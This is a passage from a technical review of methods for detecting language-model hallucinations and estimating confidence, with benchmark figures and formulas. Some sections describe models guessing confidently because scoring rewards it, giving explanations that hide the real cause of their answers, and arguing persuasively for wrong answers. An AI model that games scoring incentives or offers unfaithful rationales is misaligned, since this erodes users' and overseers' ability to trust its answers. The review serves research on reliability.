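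The simplest version of Kapoor and colleagues' method trains a small network on the activations of the unchanged model. This beat the other methods on multiple-choice questions, but for answers in the model's own words, they had to adjust the model itself with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. One variant, much like P(True), asks the model in words whether the answer is correct and trains it to reply with a token for yes or no.

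Training can make a model overconfident about its new task. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model's predictions cut the average calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised the AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the untrained methods. The approach needs access to the model's parameters, but Kapoor and colleagues found that a capable model can also learn to judge other models' answers.

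### Detecting false sentences the model wrote itself

*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 58.2% of its own hallucinations, which were false sentences it had written on request. The researchers started with 26,803 sentences whose facts are known. The model paraphrased each one, then replaced a key word to make a plausible falsehood, such as changing a musician's origin from Scotland to Ireland. In a separate prompt, the same model had to say whether each sentence contained misinformation, with or without a chain of thought. Each prompt included ten examples.

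| Model | Recall, direct verdict | Precision, direct verdict | Recall, chain of thought | Precision, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 85.1% | 58.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 86.8% | 58.4% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 84.8% | 68.5% | 89.2% |

(Llama judged a smaller sample of sentences than the other two.)

The chain of thought more than doubled recall for both OpenAI models. With it, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 84% precision on a test set in which exactly half the sentences were false. It wrongly flagged about 11% of the true sentences as false, so its precision would fall to about 21% if only one sentence in 20 were false.

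A sentence that a model falsifies on request may also differ from one it gets wrong by accident. To check this, Kadotani and colleagues hid the replaced word and had the model fill the gap. It chose the same false word in 3.2% of cases, against 0.8% expected by chance. They conclude that their sentences reproduce actual hallucinations, but the evidence is weak, since the model chose a different word in about 97% of cases. The 58.2% is best read as a measure of how well the model spots a planted error.

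### Results for newer models

For *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026), the most recent broad test, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions and had 15 models state an answer and a probability for each. The questions cover spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The Brier score is the same mean squared error that Lin and colleagues used.

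| Who answered | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guesses with 25% confidence | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at random with 25% confidence. The best models matched the volunteer, partly because they answered more questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence for every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% for every answer. By this measure, the volunteer's confidence contained more information about which answers were right.

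The mix of questions also makes the task easier than detecting hallucinations in ordinary text. A model can do fairly well by stating high confidence for calculations and 25% for unknowable facts, without separating right from wrong answers within either group. The benchmark does not cover GPT-6 or the other flagship models of late 2026.

Self-judgment can fail badly on hard questions. In an earlier test, reported in *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 39% of a set of Indian riddles correctly and then judged its own answers with "yes" or "no". It accepted every right answer but rejected only 4.3% of the wrong ones. At those rates it would accept about 97% of its answers, and only 40% of those would be right.

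### Does the judge repeat the writer's ignorance?

If a model has learned that Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1910, it will probably use the same wrong year when asked whether its answer is true. Kadotani and colleagues provide some of the best evidence of this problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. The researchers also sorted the sentences into 20 groups by views of the relevant Wikipedia pages, and recall was higher for more popular subjects (a rank correlation of 0.57). Popular subjects appear more often in training data, so asking the model seems to work worst on the subjects with the least training data, where it is also likely to hallucinate.

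Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones. A model's own mistakes are by definition answers to which it assigned enough probability to generate them.

The usual reply is that recognizing a true answer can be easier than producing one. A student who can't recall a date may still pick it out of a list. In the 2022 experiments, answers with a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than the model's answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. The benefit of showing the model several samples also supports this reply, as does the chain-of-thought result from Kadotani and colleagues. With chain-of-thought, their model caught more than twice as many false sentences without receiving any new facts, so it must have had relevant knowledge that it did not use when judging directly.

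*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to think that a model can judge its answer poorly even when it has the relevant knowledge. It reports that models' activations contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, but that the models' stated confidence depends on an almost unrelated direction in those activations.

Phalod's tests of five small open models suggest that both sides are right about different questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, using P(True) instead of the average log-probability of the chosen answer raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B from 55.5% to 88.6%. On TruthfulQA, where wrong answers often reflect widespread misconceptions, the same model improved only from 59.3% to 66.7%. TinyLlama fell from 56.2% to 36.3%, which means it tended to give its wrong answers a higher P(True) than its right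 ones.

These comparisons depend on the prompt and the baseline. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 54.8% with the default prompt and 62.0% with a prompt that presented the task as an audit. The sum of log-probabilities, which requires no second call to the model, was often a stronger baseline than their average.

The objection is stronger for factual claims like the one in the Curie example than for mathematics or code. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, or a program by tracing what it does, but a year such as 1911 has no steps to check. Unless related facts help, recognizing that year as correct requires much the same knowledge as writing it. A developer with access to a better-informed model may therefore get better results by using it as the judge.

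## Using the model's explanations as evidence

Several detectors use a model's explanations as evidence of whether an answer is true. If a model has to explain its answer about the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, for example, it may produce related facts, such as that the prize was in chemistry and came eight years after her first in 1903. The detectors differ in what the model has to explain and in how they turn the explanation into a score.

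### Recovering a name from its explanation

*Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (Luo, Xiao and Ma, 2023) introduces Self-Familiarity, a method that checks whether a model knows the subject of a question before it answers. The model explains each concept in the question, a program hides the concept's name, and the model has to recover the name from its own explanation.

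The first step is to find the concepts in each question. In the experiments, GPT-3.5 listed the named entities. A program then joins neighboring entities if the longer phrase occurs in the question, so "2023", "United States" and "debt-ceiling crisis" become one concept. It also drops everyday concepts such as "year" by comparing them with the 10,000 most common words in Wiktionary, an online dictionary.

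The tested model writes a short paragraph about each remaining concept. The program replaces the words of the concept's name with "..." and asks the model what the text is related to. A free reply could be right but hard to score, such as "Coca-Cola's biggest competitor" for Pepsi, so the program uses constrained beam search to look for the most probable reply that contains the name. The probability of that reply is the concept's familiarity score.

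If a question has several concepts, the rarest counts most. The frequency score of a concept is

f = Π exp(−pⱼ / 100),

where pⱼ is the frequency rank of its j-th word in Wiktionary. The program sorts the concepts from rarest to most common and gives each one half the weight of the one before. With familiarity scores of 0.10 for the rarer of two concepts and 0.70 for the other (invented figures), the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 and the result is 0.30. If the result is below a threshold, the model does not answer. One quirk of the formula is that all capitalized words get the same very low frequency, so a fully capitalized name counts as rarer the more words it has.

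Luo and colleagues tested four open models on 515 questions about 180 concepts, 74 of which they had made up, from seven fields including medicine and law. Their method's AUROC was about 92% or 93% for every model, while the best alternative ranged from 70% for Alpaca 7B to 87% for Vicuna 13B. Asking the model whether it recognized the concepts gave 81% for Vicuna but only 51% for Falcon 7B. Ordering the concepts by their position in the question, instead of using the elaborate weighting, lowered Vicuna's AUROC by only 0.1 points.

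These figures measure how well the method identifies questions that contain an invented concept or one that GPT-4 judged the model to have explained badly. The labels did not depend on whether the model's answer to the question was false. Self-Familiarity would probably miss the wrong year for Curie's prize, because models can easily explain who she was. It is better suited to subjects that are new to a model. In one example, Vicuna gave false information about Beyfortus, a newly approved drug, and had great difficulty recovering the drug's name from its own explanation. The method also requires control over how the model generates text, so Luo and colleagues did not test models available only through an API.

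### Justifying every candidate answer

In *Think Twice Before Trusting*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to separate right answers from wrong ones about familiar subjects by prompting the model to argue for answers it did not choose. They suspect that models are overconfident in their wrong answers partly because most detectors never prompt them to consider other answers.

For a multiple-choice question, the model first writes a justification for each option, as if that option were correct. A second prompt presents all the justifications and asks for the most likely answers, with a probability for each. The probability of the original answer is its confidence score. The order of the justifications affects the result, so the method repeats the second prompt with different orders and averages the scores.

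The table shows the AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo in percent. IMDB and Flipkart contain reviews to classify as positive or negative. In SNLI and HANS, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The last two datasets contain commonsense questions.

| Dataset | No justifications | Ordinary chains of thought | A justification for each option | The same, without shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
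| IMDB | 82.8 | 72.4 | 87.9 | 75.9 |
| Flipkart | 79.3 | 76.6 | 81.3 | 71.7 |
| SNLI | 63.6 | 67.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 |
| HANS | 53.3 | 53.7 | 69.9 | 60.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 78.7 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 80.4 |

Having the model justify every option raised the average AUROC from 71% to 81%. Giving it the same number of ordinary chains of thought raised the AUROC by less than 1 point, so the extra text alone does not explain the gain. Shuffling was necessary for the reviews, where a fixed order did worse than no justifications.

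None of these datasets tests obscure facts. The advantage also did not hold for every model. With GLM-4 on CommonsenseQA, the method had an AUROC of 72.5%, compared with 83.1% for measuring how often sampled chains of thought reached the same answer. Open-ended questions are also harder to handle because a search or another model must first supply candidate answers.

### Weighting explanations by how plausible they are

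Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, do not assign the model an answer to defend. Their method has three steps:

1. The model writes five explanations, each followed by an answer, and a program discards the answers.
2. For each explanation eₙ, the model judges whether it follows from the question. The probability of "true" becomes the weight wₙ.
3. The program gives the model the question again with one explanation at a time and reads the probability of each answer option.

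The confidence in answer a is the weighted average

Σ wₙ p(a | question, eₙ) / Σ wₙ.

Suppose three explanations have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and lead the model to give the answer "1911" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The confidence in 1911 is then 0.73, compared with 0.57 if all three counted equally. An answer gets a high score if plausible explanations consistently lead the model to it, a property Becker and Soatto call stability.

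The weights are meant to catch explanations that are well written but wrong. When Becker and Soatto had GPT-3.5 explain right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, the average token log-probabilities of the two groups overlapped heavily. The judgment in step 2 separated them better, because very low scores were common only among the wrong explanations. But the result depended on the wording, and asking whether an explanation was the most likely one did not separate right explanations from wrong ones.

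Across five multiple-choice datasets, the method's average AUROC for GPT-4 Turbo was 85.9%, compared with 80.1% for the best alternative, agreement among sampled chains of thought. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference was only about 1 point. The GPT-4 tests used 100 questions per dataset, and the model got only about eight of the physics questions wrong, so the results for single datasets are very uncertain. Most of the benefit seems to come from step 3, since the average for GPT-3.5 was 80.5% with equal weights and 81.1% with the weights added.

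The timing of the model's explanation also matters. The average AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 80.0% when it explained before answering and 76.6% when it explained afterward. Calibration was also worse on all five datasets when the explanation came afterward. An explanation written after an answer tends to support that answer, whether or not the answer is right.

Becker and Soatto also built their own version of Think Twice. It had an AUROC of 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, far below the 83.5% in the original tests, and did worse than their method on all five datasets. They think its score was lower than in the original tests most likely because they used different questions. Researchers may also put less effort into tuning a competing method than their own.

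### Comparing the reasoning of several attempts

Reasoning models write long explanations without being asked. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector called RACE that uses these explanations. In one example, three of a model's four attempts at a question gave "New York City" as the answer, but the reasoning differed and often contained false claims. A detector that compared only the answers would have missed these problems.

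RACE takes the model's main response and five more sampled responses. Reasoning traces contain many false starts, so a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, trained for this purpose, first reduces each trace to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds four equally weighted risk scores. The last column of the table shows how many points of AUROC RACE lost on HotpotQA, across five reasoning models, when Wang and colleagues left out each score.

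| Score | How RACE computes it | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning consistency | Probability that the sampled reasoning contradicts each main step, according to an entailment model | 2.0–3.3 |
| Answer uncertainty | Entropy over groups of sampled answers with similar meanings | 0.2–2.2 |
| Reasoning–answer alignment | Average token entropy of the sampled answers, given the main reasoning | 0.2–0.7 |
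| Internal coherence | Share of names and other entities in the full trace that are missing from the shortened one | 0.1–0.4 |

Reasoning consistency counts a step more heavily the more the answer depends on it. The measure of this dependence is the smaller model's attention, meaning the weights it uses to combine information from earlier tokens.

RACE had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of six reasoning models and four question sets. Its average was 79.7%, compared with 75.9% for answer uncertainty alone. Shortening the traces mattered, since adding contradictions between the raw traces to the answer score usually made the score worse. Most of the benefit came from comparing separate attempts, and checking one trace for coherence or agreement with its answer added little.

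In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors evaluate reasoning. In one test, they replaced every final answer with the correct one but left the reasoning unchanged. In another, they deleted the steps that stated the answer. Responses kept their original labels, so a detector had to use the reasoning alone to identify the responses that had originally been wrong. Across four benchmarks and five models, RACE had an average AUROC of 53% in the first test and 60% in the second. On difficult science questions answered by Gemma 3 27B, it scored 24% and 59%.

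These results suggest that a high RACE score is weak evidence of a flaw in the reasoning itself. They do not mean that RACE fails at its intended job of detecting false answers, for which it may legitimately use the answer. Zollicoffer and colleagues' own method, TRACT, averaged 67% and 68%. It compares ten traces using only features of their text, such as increasing use of hedging words, irregular step lengths and differences in vocabulary. TRACT removes answer announcements before computing these features, so its stability in these tests partly results from its design.

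Other work from 2026 also treats reasoning traces as noisy evidence. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) trains a filter to remove unhelpful steps, guided by how strongly the final answer attends to each one. The filter can be combined with several existing detectors. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) compared Qwen3 8B's activations for the same answers with and without the reasoning, and found that the reasoning sometimes hid signs of a wrong answer. RACE works without access to activations but requires the full reasoning text, which OpenAI's API does not show.

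### Questions the model writes and answers itself

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of short questions instead of an explanation. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test its claims, answers them, and then revises the draft. For the Curie sentence, one question might be "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" A reply of 1911 would contradict the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues designed the method to correct answers, but a detector could use the same contradictions to flag claims.

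The prompt for answering the questions should not include the model's draft, because the model may repeat an error in it. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions of the method on biographies written by Llama 65B. They scored each version by the percentage of facts that an automatic fact-checker found supported by Wikipedia.

| Version | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
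| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions and replies in one prompt with the draft | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| A separate prompt for each question, without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| The same, plus an explicit check for contradictions | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns shows roughly what the best version removed. Unsupported facts per biography fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

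The model was often more accurate when answering questions about single facts than when writing a draft. When it had to list people with a given profession who were born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual people correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions. When the model answered each question separately, precision on a harder set of lists was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. In examples from ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether it was true or false. This is a reason to ask for the year of Curie's prize instead of asking whether it was 1910.

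Later versions build the procedure into training. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), a more capable model writes a checking question for each training example, often by rephrasing the original question. The model being trained answers the checking question without seeing its first answer to the original question, then answers the original question again, and a judge decides whether the answers are consistent. Training leaves out the false answers so the model learns to check itself without learning the errors. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes an Arabic AI system, uses a similar five-step procedure that ends with the model answering or declining to answer.

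None of this gives the model facts it lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the original method may therefore confirm wrong answers, and adds documents from an outside source.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A good explanation is useful evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations. But models can argue for almost anything. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) instructed models to defend a given answer "no matter what", and to argue against an answer in the same way. A model could even use a true fact to defend a wrong answer. For example, it could support the wrong year for Curie's Nobel Prize by pointing out that she isolated metallic radium in 1910.

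*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such explanations on 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. In the main test, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 96 wrong and 84 right answers and the explanations for them, and the judges saw each answer with and without an explanation. On average, they rejected 42% of the wrong answers when shown no explanation, 30% when shown a plain justification, and 29% when shown a chain of thought. Arguments written with persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain justifications.

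Even when judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect", they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after seeing empty filler text.

The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 13% instead of 23% with a plain justification. Cai and colleagues found no clear change in the judges' average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The judges had mainly become more willing to accept both. AUROC might therefore hardly change, but a detector that kept its old threshold would miss more errors. A developer who adds explanations to a judging prompt should choose a new threshold.

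Some models rejected more of the wrong answers when they were given explanations. The increase was 2 to 6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 to 11 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, although Luna became more accepting on a separate set of questions. Open models were misled most, and the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 points on average. The size of the effect may be different for factual claims, because these judges could check each answer against an image, whereas a model judging a claim about Curie has only its memory.

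### Explanations that leave out the real cause

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to its answer. (This is separate from a faithfulness error, which is a conflict with a supplied document.) Becker and Soatto cite a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave unfaithful explanations. The prompts contained example questions whose correct option was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose (A) for the next question, but they gave other reasons for their choice and did not mention the pattern.

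*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed. The paper concludes that a plausible rationale from a language model likewise does not identify the source of its decision.

Self-Familiarity and Think Twice use a model's explanations to test what it knows, which can work even if the explanations are unfaithful, meaning that they don't describe how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters more for a detector that looks for errors in a reasoning trace, because the trace may omit the real cause of a wrong answer.

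*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that an explanation can be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the model's reasoning, even when the answer is false. For example, a model might answer 1910 and explain that the year came from a biography. That explanation could be entirely faithful even if the year is wrong.

### When rival explanations help

The judges in Cai and colleagues' experiment saw an argument for only one answer. Think Twice shows the model an argument for every option, and the better versions of Chain-of-Verification have the model check its original answer without seeing it. Both avoid giving one answer an unfair advantage, which may be why they improved on simpler prompts.

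*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) provides newer evidence for direct comparison, though without written justifications. It compared four ways to measure a model's confidence in a claim, using small models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Having the model choose between a positive and a negative version of the claim gave the best overall results on both benchmarks. The other three methods were separate true-or-false judgments, repeated sampling and verbalized confidence.

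Comparing candidate answers works best when the right one is among them. In the earlier example about the first person on Mars, no name is right, so comparing arguments for several names could only reveal which one sounds most plausible. The candidates should therefore include the option that nobody has been to Mars.

The model must also have learned something that favors one candidate. If it has learned that Curie won a prize in chemistry and isolated radium, but not when she won, it can generate equally good arguments for 1910 and 1911. It should then give each year about the same probability. This would lower the confidence in 1910 enough for a detector to flag it, but it would not reveal the right year.

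## Why false answers can receive high confidence

A detector can measure uncertainty when a model splits its probability between two answers, such as 1910 and 1911. Errors are harder to detect when the model gives them with as much confidence as its correct answers. These confident errors have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Errors learned from training text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a large collection of text. Suppose 95% of the texts that date Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize wrongly gave the year as 1910. A model that predicts those texts well would give "1910" a probability of about 0.95. Claim-conditioned probability and P(True) would probably be high too. Nothing inside the model marks the year as false, so a detector would need outside evidence.

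Sampling more answers may only repeat the error. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had two models from different families answer 100 trivia questions and then sampled three more answers to each. All three extra answers repeated the original error in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. But the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 96% and 94%, so they cannot have given top confidence to every repeated error. The 17 errors are enough to show that repeated errors occur but too few to estimate how common they are.

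### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. They compare writing with an easier task, which is to decide whether a given text is valid. Any language model can do this task if we count a text as valid whenever the model's probability for it is above a threshold. The test texts are half valid and half random plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

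err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are false, err_class is its error rate on the easier task, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false texts, and δ measures miscalibration.

For example, a model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern, so its error rate on the easier task is close to one half. There are also 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V| / |E| is tiny. If the model is well calibrated, the bound is close to 1, and almost all of its statements about such birthdays will be false. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. If that share is 20%, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

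A model can make these errors with low confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A calibrated model with no information would give each date a probability of about 0.003, so even the simplest detector would flag the answer. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small. If the model gave a group of texts too much or too little probability, rescaling that group's probabilities would improve the model's predictions, so training corrects the mismatch.

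Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, can make its confidence less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Post-training removes some common misconceptions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it also preserves guessing, because developers want high scores on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this grading, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

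Such a reward could also distort token probabilities, as a small calculation that is not in the paper suggests. Suppose 1910 has a 55% chance of being right and 1911 has a 45% chance. A model that picks each year in proportion to its chance scores 0.55² + 0.45², or about 0.51 points on average, while one that always answers 1910 averages 0.55. Training that maximizes the score therefore favors pushing the probability of "1910" toward 1, even though the evidence still supports only 55%.

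Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t in the prompt and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing 1910 with a 55% chance of being right would lose 3.5 points on average. With a target of 0.5, the same guess would gain 0.1 points on average. This scoring should discourage guesses when the model is uncertain. It would do little about the misconception in the earlier example, where the model's own estimate is 95%.

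### How much current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Their company, Artificial Analysis, updated it in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

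The rate is the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate is not the share of all answers that are false.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, at 4% each. The far smaller LFM3-1.7B came next at 8%, so a model does not need much factual knowledge to avoid guessing.

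Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy on this test, answering 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, was therefore over 50%. It is far more likely than the two Gemini models to guess when it lacks an answer.

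Models' tendency to guess can change quickly. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis also now gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in its overall ranking of models and avoiding hallucinations a 5% weight, so a model can lose points by guessing.

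A high rate of wrong answers does not measure how confident the model was in them. Many may have had low token probabilities and would be easy to detect. A model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure makes fewer errors, but the errors it does make are more likely to be confident. A detector could therefore have a lower AUROC on such a model, even though the model is safer to use.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

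Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that a lack of knowledge cannot explain. They first selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly all six times, once with its most probable tokens and five times with random sampling. They then put one of two short introductions before the same questions. One was a child's polite request for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and included a few deliberate spelling mistakes and the advice that guessing is better than not answering.

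Simhi and colleagues classified wrong answers as "certain" or not using the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They did this for three scores: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Depending on the model and the score, 10% to 40% of the errors counted as certain.

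Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors than base models. With the child's request, about a fifth of the base Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Larger size did not reduce this confidence in Gemma 2, which was at least as confident in its errors with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion.

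Certain questions seem prone to confident errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error under at least one of the two introductions had one under both, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. This overlap is better evidence of a special kind of error than the figure of 10% to 40%, because any imperfect score leaves some errors on the wrong side of the best threshold.

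How often this happens in ordinary use is unknown. The percentages cover only errors on questions that the model can answer, made after the researchers changed the prompt in a way they chose because it caused errors. Unlike the child's request, the Alice and Bob prompt also comes close to requesting mistakes, since it describes Alice as the smarter student and has the model answer as Bob.

Unlike misconceptions, these errors may be detectable by asking the question alone in a new prompt. The model should often return to the right answer, because it gave that answer six times in a row before the introduction was added. Chain-of-Verification similarly checks a claim without showing the model its draft. The final version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also reports that a method based on the model's activations handled these errors better than existing methods.

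Models sometimes give a wrong answer even when the correct one is among the likely alternatives. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* added up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer in Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the hallucinations from instruction-tuned models, the correct answer already had substantial probability when the model settled on a wrong one, and this share rose with model size. The alternatives give a gray-box detector some evidence of the correct answer in those cases, but little in the rest.

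### How reasoning hides doubt

Reasoning makes models more accurate, but it can make their remaining errors harder to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared open models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a chain of thought, measuring how well the probability of the chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones.

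| Model and test | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, chain of thought | AUROC, direct | AUROC, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.50 | 97.67 | 85.98 | 77.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.79 | 91.57 | 79.97 | 76.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.41 | 87.94 | 78.15 | 70.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, MMLU | 54.62 | 77.36 | 71.78 | 64.23 |

On ARC-Challenge, the entropy of Llama's answers fell by 72%. For the DeepSeek model, Cheng and colleagues also plotted the probabilities of wrong answers. These tended to be low without reasoning, but with reasoning they were about as high as the probabilities of the answers overall.

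A false answer can receive high confidence because the model mostly copies its final answer from its own reasoning. Any uncertainty about a year, for example, lies earlier, where the reasoning could have led to either 1910 or 1911. Sampling several complete attempts would reveal that uncertainty, because some would end in 1910 and others in 1911.

Part of the drop in AUROC may be less worrying, because reasoning probably corrects many of the errors the model was unsure about, which token probabilities detect best. Llama's errors on ARC-Challenge also fell from about 111 to 27, so its lower AUROC there is based on very few wrong answers. The MMLU result is more reliable because almost 1,200 errors remained after reasoning, and Llama's AUROC fell by only 4 points on that benchmark.

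Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors on open-ended questions and summaries, with three styles of reasoning prompt. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. They conclude that detectors based on agreement between samples were the most robust and those based on self-evaluation the least. In one example, a model gave a wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film after reasoning that cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still produced the right film in three of 15 answers for one detector and one of 20 for another.

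The counts for individual detectors only partly support this conclusion. Out of 96 comparisons per detector, AUROC fell in 68 for the version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a language model to compare sampled answers, in 64 for perplexity, and in 56 for the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an entailment model to find contradictions between samples. It fell in 48 for EigenScore, which measures how much the activations of sampled answers differ, and in only 41 for the attention score, which needs white-box access but no sampling. These counts ignore the size of each change, so a detector with few declines could still have lost more AUROC overall.

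### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

On an unfamiliar task, the confidence that current models state can be useless for judging whether their answers are correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on the narrow task of matching answers to their authors' ages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12.

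Training can improve how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, but what the model learns depends on the questions. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without reasoning. The study measured accuracy as the probability a model gave to the correct option. Before training, the correlation between this probability and the models' stated confidence was 0.04. After training, its correlation with the trained predictor's output was 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

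Yax and colleagues then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or only consistency, which they define as 1 − H / ln M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over a question's M options. Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence uses the same formula with tokens instead of options. Accuracy and consistency can differ greatly. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 0.88.

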